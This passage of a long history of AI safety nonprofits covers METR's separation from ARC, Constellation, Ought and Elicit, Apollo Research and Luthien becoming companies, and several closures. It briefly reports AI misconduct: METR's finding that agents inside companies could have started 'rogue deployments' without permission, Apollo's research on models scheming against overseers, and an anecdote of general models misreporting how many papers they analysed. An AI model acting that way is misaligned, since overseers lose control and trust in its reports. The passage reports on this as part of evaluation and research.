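4. If the action could do harm, they simulate the result. When the model sends an email, for example, a researcher receives it and replies.
5. The model proposes its next action, and the cycle repeats. If it gets stuck, the researchers make small changes to the setup to see whether it can then succeed.

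The best public models of the time failed at fairly basic steps. ARC Evals warned that these failures offered little reassurance, partly because it had not yet tried training the models to overcome their weaknesses.

Barnes ran the project, with Christiano and Holden Karnofsky as advisers. Its work was "largely siloed" from the rest of ARC, and in March 2023 it gained its own chief of staff, Emma Abele, according to METR's *Emma Abele*. From late 2022, Christiano also worked with Barnes and Hjalmar Wijk on what AI companies should promise to do when a model did well on such tests. This led to responsible scaling policies, in which a company states in advance what results would make it stop building more powerful models until it has better safeguards. Anthropic published the first, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar policies. Barnes told Filan that the central idea came mostly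 from her group, though Anthropic had developed some of its approach independently.

### What ARC supplied

Working within ARC let Barnes hire people without first setting up a corporation, finding a board and applying for tax exemption. ARC already had donors, some of whom were willing to replace its FTX grant, and Karnofsky helped run Open Philanthropy.

ARC's reputation probably helped too, though it is hard to separate from the reputations of the people involved. OpenAI named ARC in its published description of its GPT-4 testing as the group that had received early access. Christiano had once led a team at OpenAI, but Barnes had also worked there. OpenAI approached her team as part of a broader program of outside testing, so she might have received the same invitation at another organization.

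To separate, the team needed a new nonprofit corporation with its own board, bank account and payroll. Dividing the money was legally simple, since both organizations were charities.

The relationships with AI companies were less straightforward. ARC Evals worked under nondisclosure agreements, and a new corporation usually has to sign its own. ARC Evals had few other contractual rights to transfer. In May 2024, five months after the separation, METR wrote that it had no formal arrangement guaranteeing access to any company's models. The companies were cooperating voluntarily, and their goodwill toward Barnes and her colleagues seems to have continued after the separation.

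### Why the team left

ARC Evals announced on September 19, 2023 that it planned to leave ARC within months. On December 4 it took the name METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. METR's *Updates* describes this as the end of an "incubation period," which suggests that the team had outgrown a temporary arrangement. Barnes later gave a similar account, recalling that the evaluations work had "increasingly" become a real organization.

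Other reasons for the split have to be inferred. The two halves of ARC needed different people and different amounts of money. A theory group has little need for the engineers and contractors who build and run tests, and its directors may not want to be responsible for experiments on unreleased AI models.

Confidentiality probably mattered as well. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes how METR now keeps companies' secrets even from its own staff. Only researchers working on a model's evaluation can see what the model writes. Staff refer to each unreleased model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda," and each evaluation has its own secret copy of the testing code. If METR had stayed at ARC, it would have had to keep this information from ARC's theorists too.

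Leaving also made METR responsible for its own security. In 2026 attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models, and later systematically probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information.

### ARC and METR since the separation

After the evaluations team left, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) went back to being a theory group, and its leaders could give theory their full attention. ARC lost its best-known project and its regular dealings with AI companies, but its theorists had never depended on either. By January 2026, Jacob Hilton had replaced Christiano as head, and ARC listed five full-time researchers and four collaborators, including the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

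METR grew quickly, and in late 2026 it listed 25 technical and seven operations staff, not counting its leaders and policy staff. Earlier that year it hired a chief operating officer, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). METR's best-known finding is that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete doubled about every seven months over six years. Its president, Chris Painter, submitted written testimony to the US Senate in September 2026 about the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents.

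In October 2024, METR announced its first institutional-scale funding, which came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. In August 2026, METR reported raising about $71 million in commitments in six months. That is about twice what the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimated SFF gave to the whole field in 2025, though donors may pay the commitments over several years.

The donors METR names include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, Longview, SFF and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is not among them. The list is incomplete, but it suggests that METR has unusually broad support for a field where one funder has paid for most of the work. Some of these donors might not have given to a theory group, so separating from one may have made fundraising easier. Growing public interest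 in AI risk probably helped at least as much.

### Free of the companies' money, dependent on their access

An evaluator that takes money from the companies it assesses has a reason to be lenient. METR has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it has tightened its rule on donations from their employees. Barnes wrote in an earlier fundraising appeal, *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, that METR would accept donations from individual employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half its funding. According to METR's *Why donate?*, it now refuses all donations made by employees of the leading AI companies or at their direction.

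METR probably made the change because these employees often own shares in their companies, and those shares could lose value after a bad assessment. The stricter rule costs METR donations from some of the people most likely to understand its work and be able to afford a large gift. METR also competes with AI companies for researchers, and Barnes wrote that rising pay at those companies made it harder to recruit.

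When Barnes left OpenAI in 2022, she owned shares in the company and signed a secret agreement not to disparage it. She told Filan that she had pledged to give away 80 percent of the shares and had sold all of them by the end of 2023. She had largely forgotten about the agreement and thought it made little difference, because nondisclosure agreements already covered most of what she might want to reveal. Her explanation answers the suspicion that OpenAI had bought her silence, but it also shows how little her team was free to report.

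ARC Evals had once considered certifying companies that met its safety standards. In May 2024, after people had begun to treat it as an auditor, METR wrote that nobody should consider its work on GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude an audit. It called the work informal pilots or research collaborations. METR had not been able to train GPT-4 on particular tasks or test the final version, and it had no right to publish what it found.

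By 2026, METR had negotiated better terms. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. Companies had held the right to approve some earlier evaluations, but for this report they could decide only which of their confidential information METR published. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to shut down.

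METR acknowledged the limits of this arrangement. Any company could have withdrawn partway through without the public knowing. Companies could also remove confidential details, and METR disclosed these removals only if it thought the missing details were highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor important to its assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It also said that its need for good working relationships had influenced the rules and its decisions along the way.

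A reader who commented on the report wrote that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." Leaving ARC could not solve this problem, because only OpenAI can provide an unreleased OpenAI model, whereas METR can replace a donor. The companies also give METR a lot of free use of their models, which it needs for research as well as evaluations.

METR's main protection is that a company might look bad if it refused to cooperate. That protection has probably grown with METR's reputation, but a company under commercial pressure could decide to accept the criticism. Barnes told Filan in 2024 that outside evaluators could not provide real oversight until companies, an industry standard or governments guaranteed them access and let them disclose results.

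### Constellation leaves Redwood

Redwood was already running Constellation in late 2021. In a hiring post, Redwood described it as a shared office meant to help organizations concerned with humanity's long-term future exchange knowledge and work together. People from ARC, MIRI and Open Philanthropy often worked there. Open Philanthropy, Redwood's largest funder, paid Redwood for using the office.

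In May 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended a $3 million grant for the office. Good Ventures' grant record, *Constellation*, still describes it as a project of Redwood. The IRS recognized Constellation Institute as a charity in January 2024, according to Holdings' profile *Constellation Institute Inc*, which is based on public records. The separation therefore probably happened in the second half of 2023 or early 2024, though the tax ruling does not show when the lease, staff and money moved.

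Constellation probably separated because Redwood had become too small and uncertain to run an office for so many others, though this is also an inference. If Redwood's leaders had carried out their plan to dissolve it while it still owned Constellation, they would have had to find another charity to take over the office or risk leaving about twenty organizations without one. Making Constellation a separate charity removed that risk and relieved Redwood, a tiny research group, of a job that had little to do with research.

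Nate Thomas, Redwood's former chief executive, became chief executive of Constellation. Redwood Research's *Nate Thomas* shows that he was still chairing Redwood's board in November 2024. He has since stepped down as Constellation's chief executive, and by May 2026 Nicole Ross held the post on an interim basis.

The change made less difference to Constellation's funding. Open Philanthropy later recommended another $3.2 million, this time for general support, and called Constellation an "independent research center" in *Constellation general support*. Holdings lists annual revenue of $13.1 million and assets of $18.3 million. Redwood's leaders were still uneasy about money in 2025, so Constellation probably now has more money than Redwood, which created it. Redwood seems to have lost little it still wanted, and Constellation's website includes praise from a Redwood researcher.

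Constellation now supports new projects itself. It argues that AI safety groups in Berkeley benefit from being close together, as companies in an industrial cluster do, because they can find staff and funders more easily and learn things from their neighbors that people rarely write down. This is plausible, and METR's own start depended on similar advantages. But people who share an office, a funder and a circle of friends may also make the same mistakes.

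### Old ties after a legal separation

Some ties between the new organizations and their parent nonprofits continued after they separated. Several people have held positions at more than one of these organizations, though not all at the same time.

| Person | Positions |
|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Founded and led ARC; sat on the boards of Redwood and METR |
| Holden Karnofsky | Helped lead Open Philanthropy; sat on Redwood's board; advised ARC Evals |
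| Nate Thomas | Led Redwood; led Constellation while chairing Redwood's board |
| Buck Shlegeris | Helps lead Redwood; sits on ARC's board |

While Christiano sat on METR's board, he connected it to its former parent, ARC. This posed little threat to METR's evaluations because METR doesn't evaluate ARC. Karnofsky's role was more awkward because he was married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, while he was advising a team that tested Anthropic's models. Nothing suggests that he influenced a result, but an outsider deciding whether to trust the team would have wanted to know about the marriage.

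The ties between the research groups matter more when the work is going badly and the board has to consider whether the organization should continue. A director from a neighboring group may depend on the organization's leaders for advice, staff or a favorable word to a funder. Shlegeris has been unusually blunt about Redwood's own failures, so he may be a better check on ARC than most outsiders. But that depends on his character, and the next director may be less blunt.

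### Why successful spin-offs are easy to find

A team that starts inside an existing nonprofit can find out whether its work is useful, and whether anyone will fund it, before it builds an organization. If the work fails, the parent can stop it. ARC took on some legal and reputational risk for Barnes's project, but did not have to commit to supporting a large evaluations group permanently.

The record of spin-offs looks better than it should because a project usually becomes a separate charity only after it has a leader, staff and donors of its own. Projects that fall short shut down inside the parent, often without public notice, and nobody counts them as failed spin-offs. METR's success doesn't show that most projects inside alignment nonprofits do well, or that they would do better if they left.

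Some teams, such as MIRI's Agent Foundations researchers, leave because the parent has lost confidence in them, and they start with much less. A team can also leave successfully without remaining a charity. Apollo Research left its fiscal sponsor and later became a company.

METR separated under very favorable conditions, since companies wanted its evaluations and donors were willing to pay for them. The separation can reasonably be called a success because METR kept the cooperation it had at ARC, attracted much more money and later won the right to publish without the companies' approval. Constellation is harder to judge. It has survived and grown, but a shared office is meant to improve other people's research, and nobody knows what its tenants would have achieved elsewhere.

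## Nonprofit research groups that became companies: Ought, Apollo Research and Luthien, 2018–2026

Ought, Apollo Research and Luthien moved their work into for-profit public benefit corporations (PBCs), while METR and Constellation remained charities after leaving their parent organizations. Ought did so in 2023, after years of research and product development. Apollo announced its conversion in January 2026, and Luthien followed within a few months.

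### Splitting a hard judgment into small ones

Andreas Stuhlmüller's nonprofit, Ought, wanted to know whether a group could answer a hard question if each member saw only a small part of it, an approach it called factored cognition. This matters for alignment because people may have to judge the work of AI systems that know more than they do. They might not be able to follow a whole argument, but they could perhaps check it one step at a time, or have small, trustworthy models do so.

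In a 2022 question-and-answer session, Ought used the example "Was this a double-blind study?" A medical trial is double-blind if neither the participants nor the researchers know who is receiving the real treatment. The question splits up as follows:

- Did the participants know which treatment they were getting?
  - Was there a placebo?
    - Which paragraphs of the paper mention placebos?
    - Does this paragraph state that there was a placebo?
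  - Did the participants know whether they were in the placebo group?
- Did the researchers know who was getting which treatment?

Whoever checks whether a paragraph mentions a placebo needs to read only that paragraph, and replies with a confidence level and the phrases that support it. The answers are then combined. For example, if there was a placebo and neither the participants nor the researchers knew who received it, the study was double-blind. Someone who doubts the conclusion can look for the step that went wrong.

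AI systems could not yet reason well enough to do this in 2018 and 2019, so Ought experimented mainly with people. At first, participants split up a task, did the parts and put the results together. According to Ought's *What we do and why* (2019), any interesting task needed an enormous number of parts. In March 2019 Ought began splitting up the evaluation of answers instead. It reasoned that checking an answer can be easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku, and that experts or AI systems could supply the answers.

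The new experiments were games in which a judge had to decide what a critic thought of a music album but could read only 650 characters of the review. Two experts who had read the whole review gave different answers, and one was trying to mislead the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions. Each question started another game, in which a new judge had to decide which expert's reply was honest. The experts could lie about anything except what the review said and where.

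These games also grew too large. One lasted more than two months, and 22 people completed 195 assignments without answering the original question. Ought had hoped that players would discover good strategies by trying to win, but many of their strategies suited only this game. By October 2019, Ought had not shown that the method worked reliably.

### The last experiment

Ought then tried a simpler experiment using Roger Ebert's film reviews. An expert read a review, made a clearly true or clearly false claim about it, and supported the claim with subclaims and quotes. A second expert picked quotes to rebut each step. Each judge saw one step and estimated how likely it was to be valid. A claim was accepted only if every step passed.

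Ought (2020) reported these results:

| What the argument contained | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotes | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| The claim, subclaims and quotes for each | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The quotes clearly helped the judges, since rejecting every claim would have been right only 51 percent of the time. But showing a judge a claim with all its quotes does not split the problem up much. Whether adding subclaims helped is a better test of factored cognition, and the rise in accuracy from 65 to 69 percent is too small to tell.

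Even these figures overstate the method's accuracy, because Ought chose the passing scores after seeing which worked best. With other passing scores, the arguments with subclaims led to the right answer 59 or 55 percent of the time. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step, and Ought called the method brittle.

One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotes, in which the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats," sounded convincing. But the reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, and mentioned elsewhere that one was a college graduate. This evidence was spread across the review, so the second expert could not fit it into a short quote. This is a serious problem for factored cognition, which requires that people can work without most of the context.

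Ought suggested trying larger arguments and rebuttals in the second expert's own words, but it ended the experiments without publishing a test of either. One of its researchers shared the results on LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020). In the only comment, Wei Dai described the experiments as not very conclusive and asked whether this was the final update.

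In its 2022 session, Ought said it had built a product partly so that its plans for real users would help it decide which tasks to study. Choosing a task had been about as hard as designing the method. When an experiment failed, Ought had found it hard to tell whether factored cognition was at fault or whether a simpler task would have tested it better. Redwood had a similar problem with its injury classifier, but responded by looking for simpler tasks.

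### Elicit

Ought's product was Elicit, which *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) introduced as a tool for forecasts that depend on human judgment, such as whether the Supreme Court would overturn a particular ruling. Users did most of the reasoning themselves, but Ought planned for language models to suggest subquestions and eventually whole decompositions. Ought still described factored cognition as "yet unproven."

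In 2021 Elicit became an assistant for reviewing scientific papers. It divided the work into small steps, such as searching, summarizing and classifying. In its account of that year, Ought argued that developers should supervise each step of an AI system's reasoning rather than train the whole system on its final answers. Nobody can check answers to questions about the distant future in time, and a system that learns only from people's approval may learn to give answers that look right but aren't.

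This argument gave Ought a reason to want factored cognition to work, but the experiments had not shown that it did. Elicit's early tasks probably suited the method better than film criticism did, because a reader can usually find out whether a study used a placebo from its methods section but may need to read several paragraphs to work out a critic's opinion.

Ought also saw advantages in being a charity. When a reader suggested putting less emphasis on commercial success, someone replying for Ought said it had "no obligation to make a commercially successful product." In August 2022 Ought acknowledged that the features most useful to customers sometimes taught it nothing about alignment, and said that being a for-profit would probably make it harder to make good choices about this.

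### The 2023 sale

Thirteen months later, Elicit became a public benefit corporation. In September 2023, it announced a $9 million investment round led by the fund Fifty Years. At the time, more than 200,000 researchers were using Elicit each month, up from about 1,500 people at the end of 2021. The round was the company's first and raised more than twice the $3.8 million in donations that Ought had once announced.

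Ought sold its intellectual property (IP) to Elicit, and most of its staff moved to the company. According to Ought, the decision was made by three directors who had no conflict of interest in the new company: Owain Evans, Paul Christiano and Owen Cotton-Barratt. They took advice from nonprofit lawyers and obtained an independent valuation of the IP. Ought received an equity stake in Elicit, but the board's statement doesn't give the size of the stake or the price of the IP.

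The directors were independent of the company but already knew Ought's work. Evans had helped run the film review experiments, and Christiano had donated to Ought and publicly recommended it. This probably helped them understand what they were selling.

The board had also held the power to approve the sale for only a few months. According to a copy of Ought's tax filing on Siviq, Stuhlmüller had the exclusive right to vote on any sale of substantially all of Ought's assets until May 2023, when new bylaws gave that right to the board. Without this change, the vote would have belonged to Stuhlmüller, a co-founder of Elicit.

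The board argued that Elicit could grow faster as a company and that the value of the stake made the sale financially prudent for Ought. It expected Ought to do very little for the next few years, but said Ought might resume work if Elicit returned profits to its investors. Ought has been nearly dormant as a result. Charity Navigator's *Ought Inc*, which uses tax data for fiscal 2025, still lists Ought as a charity and describes it as "currently building Elicit."

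ProPublica's *Ought Inc* shows that the charity had total assets of $1.96 million in 2024. If the charity still held its stake then, its accounts valued the stake at no more than that. The shares may be worth much more, because accounts do not always reflect the latest price of a private company's shares.

### Elicit in 2026

Elicit raised another $22 million in February 2025 at a valuation of $100 million. By then it had more than 400,000 monthly users.

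Large drug companies have since become important customers. By April 2026 Elicit had agreements with about 30 percent of the top 20, according to Elicit's *What's going on in AI?* (2026). Its best market so far is health economics, where drug companies estimate whether a treatment is worth its price. These estimates combine clinical trials, economic models and patient records, and are hard to check.

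Elicit still uses factored cognition, breaking tasks into parts, verifying the parts separately and checking where claims come from. Its research agent writes a small program that applies the same steps to every paper. In *Radically Better Reasoning*, an episode of the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, Stuhlmüller described asking Claude, ChatGPT and Elicit to analyze about 100 papers. When his team asked how many they had really analyzed, he said, the general-purpose models' replies indicated that they had not analyzed all of them.

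That is an anecdote from someone selling a rival product, but Stuhlmüller was less partisan about the underlying research question. He said it was still unclear how much of the solution lay in checking a system's process and how much in checking its output. Elicit has shown that people will pay for systems that work in visible steps, but not that such steps would let people supervise an AI system trying to deceive them, as one of the experts tried to do in Ought's 2019 experiments.

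### Cash or shares

A charity that sells its work to a company can take cash, shares or some of each. For example, if it sells software worth $2 million to a new company that is then worth $10 million in total, it could take $2 million in cash, 20 percent of the shares, or $1 million in cash and 10 percent of the shares.

| What happens to the company | All cash | All shares | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
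| It fails | $2 million | $0 | $1 million |
| It grows tenfold and issues no new shares | $2 million | $20 million | $11 million |
| It grows tenfold, but new investors now own 40 percent | $2 million | $12 million | $7 million |

The case with new investors is more realistic, since most startups sell new shares as they grow. In that case, the charity's stake falls from 20 percent to 12 percent. If the company could only fail or grow in this way, the shares would be worth more on average than cash as long as the chance of growth was above one in six.

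Besides the average, a charity has to consider when, or whether, it will have money to spend. In the hypothetical budget near the start of this history, $2 million in cash would pay for the eight-person research group for about 13 months. Shares in a private company provide no cash until someone buys them or the company distributes profits, which may take ten years or never happen.

This delay mattered less for Ought because most of its staff had left, so it had few salaries to pay. Its board was betting that a larger sum later would do more good than continuing its research in 2023. If Elicit fails, Ought's shares may be worth nothing.

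### Apollo Research's conversion

Apollo Research tests AI models for scheming, in which a model hides its real aims from the people overseeing it. On January 20, 2026, Apollo announced that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor to become a public benefit corporation.

Apollo Research (2026) gave several reasons for becoming a company. Demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly, and it thought a nonprofit would struggle to keep up. It also thought that safety tools were far behind where they needed to be, and that a company could more easily grow large enough to help. Finally, it expected AI safety to become a large market and wanted to influence how that market developed.

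METR's fundraising later that year casts some doubt on the argument about scale, since METR is also an evaluator and stayed a nonprofit. But Apollo could not have known how much METR would raise, and its plans went beyond evaluations. Donors may be less willing to pay for commercial software and the engineers and salespeople it needs.

The new company hired an outside firm to value the IP it wanted, then bought it from the nonprofit at the appraised price. Apollo did not disclose the price or say whether the company paid in cash. It said it had been open with its funders about a possible conversion, which it had first raised publicly in 2023. Anyone who donated after that could have known a conversion was possible, which answers part of a donor's likely complaint.

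Fifty Years, which had led Elicit's first funding round, also led Apollo's. Other investors included Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson. Apollo said investors had offered more than it wanted to take, but did not disclose how much it raised. Philanthropic funding would continue to pay for part of its governance work and some of its research.

To protect its purpose, Apollo reserved the third and sixth seats on its board as "mission seats." The directors who hold them must be independent of the company and its funders, and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first mission director is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts of AI progress. The board had three seats at the time of the announcement, so the other two directors could outvote him. If the board grows to six seats, mission directors will hold two,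 still a minority.

Apollo had not decided what would happen to the nonprofit. It said only that the remaining money would go toward the nonprofit's mission, for example by helping others work on evaluations, the science of scheming or policies to prevent people from losing control of AI.

By May 2026, Apollo Research had a product called Watcher, which monitors AI coding agents. One part blocks or redirects an agent that is about to do something undesirable, and another helps customers analyze what their agents have already done. *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) also announced that the company's first priority in scheming research was to understand whether and how future models would come to scheme, which tests of existing models could not show. Evaluations had become the second priority.

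Commercial motives don't easily explain this change, because basic research on future models is even harder to sell than evaluations. Apollo also kept speaking publicly about risks. That fall, its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, testified to the US Senate about scheming and warned that tools for detecting misaligned AI were getting worse. He could have given the same testimony as the head of a charity, but Apollo now has a monitoring product to sell, which gives him a commercial interest in people believing his warnings.

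### Luthien's conversion

Luthien was a much younger organization when it converted, and was still waiting for the IRS to make donations to it tax-deductible. It had joined Seldon Lab, a startup program that ran from January to April 2026 and accepted only for-profits. Luthien also said that companies were adopting coding agents quickly and that grants arrived too slowly for it to keep up.

Luthien formed a Delaware public benefit corporation and discussed existing grants with each funder individually. It described a transfer of IP as "not applicable" because its founders had assigned their own IP to the company when they incorporated it. But any code the founders wrote as employees of the nonprofit would normally have belonged to the nonprofit, so Luthien's explanation holds only if there was no such code, or none worth paying for.

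The notice presented Apollo's conversion as a model that Luthien was adapting. But Luthien had no outside valuation and no independent director. Its charter allows a separate "Mission Guardian" organization to elect a director, an idea it compares to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Luthien had put off the appointment and set no deadline.

Luthien relied more on its founders, whose shares carry seven times the usual votes. If all other shares have one vote each, the founders control the company as long as they own more than one-eighth of it. This would stop investors from forcing Luthien to abandon its purpose during its early funding rounds, but the founders could still abandon it themselves.

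### Did the charities get a fair price?

Donors might object that they paid for risky early research and investors then bought the results cheaply. Ought and Apollo can reply that outside experts set the value. Ought's directors also had no interest in the buyer. These are sensible precautions, but neither organization has published its valuation, so donors cannot check whether the experts' assumptions were reasonable.

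Taking shares gives a charity some protection against a low valuation. Suppose the software valued at $2 million in the invented example was actually worth $4 million, which would make the company worth $12 million. A charity that took cash would lose $2 million, while one that took 20 percent of the shares would have a stake worth $2.4 million and lose $1.6 million. The protection is larger when the charity's work makes up most of the company's value, because the charity then gets a larger share.

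Elicit's $100 million valuation does not prove that Ought sold too cheaply, because investors had put in $9 million since the sale and the staff had spent another 17 months improving the product. Part of Elicit's value at the time of the sale also came from its staff, who might have started a competing company if Ought had refused to sell, leaving Ought with software that nobody maintained.

### Pressure from customers and investors

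In its April 2026 update, Elicit acknowledged that it could not start with problems that lacked good revenue potential, even though it wanted to reach the problems it ultimately cared about. It also acknowledged that health economics was not the most central subject for managing the arrival of advanced AI, and that much of the work was persuading authorities that a drug was worthwhile. A tool built to improve people's reasoning could therefore end up helping drug companies argue for higher prices.

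Elicit answered that it could also help regulators, which would raise the standard of argument on both sides. It hoped to use its income and experience from drug companies to expand into government and policy. The plan is reasonable, but it delays the work most relevant to Ought's original purpose and depends on Elicit choosing to move into less profitable markets later.

A nonprofit that depends on one large funder also faces pressure and may choose projects that the funder likes, while a company with many customers can survive losing any one of them. Unlike a customer, though, a donor may pay for research that produces unwelcome results. Donors paid for experiments that showed Ought's method was brittle, but a drug company has no reason to fund a larger version of them.

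### Selling to the companies under evaluation

Apollo has a more direct conflict of interest because it evaluates AI companies' models and also wants those companies as customers. It said it would prioritize selling its products to companies at the forefront of developing or using AI agents. A company that disliked an evaluation could cancel a software contract or decide not to sign one. METR avoids this problem by refusing money from AI companies.

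Apollo's main protection is a separate product team. The monitoring group contains both researchers and product staff, who draw on each other's work, but a different team studies scheming. This may prevent a salesperson from editing an evaluation, but the same chief executive and board are still responsible for both the company's income and its willingness to criticize a customer.

The conflict is weaker for Watcher, the monitoring product, because customers want it to catch dangerous mistakes by their own agents and may notice if it doesn't. An AI company may benefit from a lenient published evaluation, while the public bears the risk. Apollo could reduce the conflict by refusing to sell products to any company whose models it evaluates, but it would then lose some of the customers it most wants.

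### Which safeguards are binding?

The authorities can enforce the rule that charitable assets must stay in charity. After a sale, however, the rule applies only to what the charity received, not to what the company does with the IP.

The directors of a Delaware PBC also have a legal duty to weigh its public purpose. Under section 367 of Delaware's General Corporation Law, only shareholders who together hold at least 2 percent of a private company's shares can sue to enforce this duty, so donors, customers and the public cannot. An equity stake could therefore give a charity some legal influence as well as money. If Elicit is a Delaware company and Ought owns at least 2 percent of it, Ought could sue directors it believed were ignoring the company's purpose.

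Provisions in a company's charter are binding until the company amends them. Luthien's charter authorizes a mission director but does not require anyone to appoint one. Apollo has not said whether its charter guarantees the mission seats, whether shareholders could abolish those seats, or who can remove the directors who hold them. If the board created the seats without a charter provision, a later board could probably abolish them.

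Luthien's founders also signed pledges committing themselves to its mission. Its notice does not mention any penalty for breaking them.

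## Organizations that closed, 2023–2026

The groups that closed between 2023 and 2026 advised newcomers, lobbied Congress or studied the far future, and no investor wanted to buy that work. By contrast, when Ought stopped its research, a company bought its software and hired most of its staff. Most of the groups that closed ran out of money, but Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute closed with a large part of its biggest grant unspent.

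### AI Safety Support waits for an answer

AI Safety Support helped people enter alignment research, especially those who knew nobody in the field. It offered advice, free health coaching, a newsletter and an online chat community. The Australian charity behind it acted as a fiscal sponsor for other projects. In 2023, some time after the work had stopped, its founder announced that the program was paused indefinitely.

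The founder of AI Safety Support wrote that lack of money was only part of the reason for closing, and did not want offers of funding. When readers asked for more detail, the founder confirmed being burnt out as well as out of money. The organization had applied to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and spent the last of its cash while waiting for a decision. By then, even a full grant would not have helped, because the founder no longer wanted to be in charge the next time the money ran low.

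A private donor might have prevented the closure. A few weeks before the announcement, the founder had spoken to someone who could have funded the whole program for a year. The donor hesitated mainly because LTFF had not decided whether to fund it, and assumed that LTFF's managers had concerns the donor didn't know about.

A few days after announcing the pause, the founder learned that LTFF was itself short of money. The founder reasoned that the fund would already have rejected an application below its normal standard, so the long wait was a mildly good sign, although the donor had taken it as a bad one. If the founder had known about the shortage earlier, they could have explained this to the donor, who might have helped both the organization and LTFF.

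One commenter believed that AI Safety Support shut down "100% because of lack of funding." The founder's account is more reliable, but the two are compatible. The same commenter pointed out that people who don't get paid tend to quit and move on. Months of waiting for a grant decision could well burn someone out, and getting the grant afterward doesn't reverse that.

The founder asked funders for better communication more than for faster decisions. A fund that is short of money can tell applicants so in one email, which lets them look for other funding or start closing while they can still afford to.

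### Arkose gets answers without reasons

Arkose tried to interest experienced machine learning researchers, such as professors and research engineers, in AI safety. Its staff emailed people who had papers accepted at the main conferences, offered the most promising ones a one-to-one call, and helped them with their next steps. Arkose spoke to 311 professionals between December 2023 and June 2025, and found 179 of them through these emails.

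It reported that 78 percent of survey respondents said the first call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. Only 52 percent of the 311 filled in the survey, so about 126 are known to have said this. The true figure for all 311 could be anywhere from 41 percent, if every nonrespondent would have answered no, to 89 percent, if they would all have answered yes.

Shortly before it closed, Arkose appealed for $200,000. With its remaining money, this would have funded another year and 300 to 800 calls, or roughly $250 to $670 of new money per call. Even at $670 a call, and on the least favorable reading of the survey, donors would have paid about $1,600 for each researcher who reported an effect.

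Arkose considered it a great outcome to get a professor involved one to three months sooner, and $1,600 would be a low price for that. Whether donors would have got that outcome for their money depends on what people meant by "accelerated." Someone who has just had a friendly call might say they were accelerated because they now intend to read an article. Arkose sent another short form six months later and said that people had taken various concrete steps, but it could not publish all of its evidence.

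Several funders told Arkose that it fell just short of their standard. Over its last year it applied to all the major funders of this kind of work and several minor ones, and got little feedback, often none. It guessed that funders might fear that clumsy outreach could put senior researchers off the subject.

That guess matters because the possible objections called for different responses. If funders doubted the survey, Arkose could have tracked what people did after their calls. If they thought the outreach itself was too risky, better evidence of its benefits might not have changed their minds. With little funding left and no way to tell which objection applied, Arkose decided against a drastic redesign and closed in 2025.

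### The Center for AI Policy runs out of time

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) lobbied the US Congress for a law requiring independent audits of the most advanced AI systems, backed by a small government office that could block a release. As a 501(c)(4) organization, CAIP could campaign for particular laws and candidates, but its donors couldn't deduct their gifts from taxable income, and many foundations can't or won't fund such groups.

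In spring 2025, CAIP's executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, made an unsuccessful appeal for funding, warning that the organization would otherwise have to shut down within 30 days. He listed 406 meetings with congressional offices, 20 events and 14 research papers in less than two years. Three offices had accepted CAIP's edits to their draft bills, though none of those bills passed.

A former employee later considered whether CAIP had been ineffective, whether funders expected too much of advocacy groups, and whether the funding system favored research. The employee first blamed the funders, but gave more weight to CAIP's own mistakes after talking to people who knew the funders well.

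CAIP's staffing history supports that change of mind. Its first team, in June 2023, was four volunteers with no political experience, and most of them left soon after the first professionals arrived. Green-Lowe joined to write legislation but also ended up managing and recruiting staff and, until October 2024, writing every funding application. Several people told the former employee that CAIP's worst mistake was hiring too quickly, which put people in jobs that didn't suit them. CAIP reached its full size of ten in January 2025, a few months before it ran out of money.

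A general refusal to fund advocacy is a less likely explanation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had supported CAIP more than once, along with other lobbying groups, and Open Philanthropy had recommended a significant grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation, another lobbying group. But CAIP's tax status left it with fewer funders to turn to after a mistake. Redwood Research also hired many people before it knew what it wanted to do, but it survived with the help of one very large funder.

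Nobody can say with confidence how much Congress would have done for AI safety if CAIP had survived. The former employee conceded this and argued that CAIP had mainly been building relationships for a moment that had not yet come. A donor may be unable to tell whether a lobbying group is preparing well for such a moment or wasting its time, since it may look idle either way.

### The Future of Humanity Institute can't spend its money

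The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford in 2005. It studied threats to humanity's survival and hired its first technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. It peaked at about 40 staff just before the pandemic.

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was well funded. Its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), describes a £13.3 million grant from Open Philanthropy in 2018. The donation behind the grant was then the largest in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed FHI. Much of the money went unspent because the faculty had little administrative capacity for hiring and then froze it from 2020. The freeze also covered fundraising, and lead researchers and many junior ones left.

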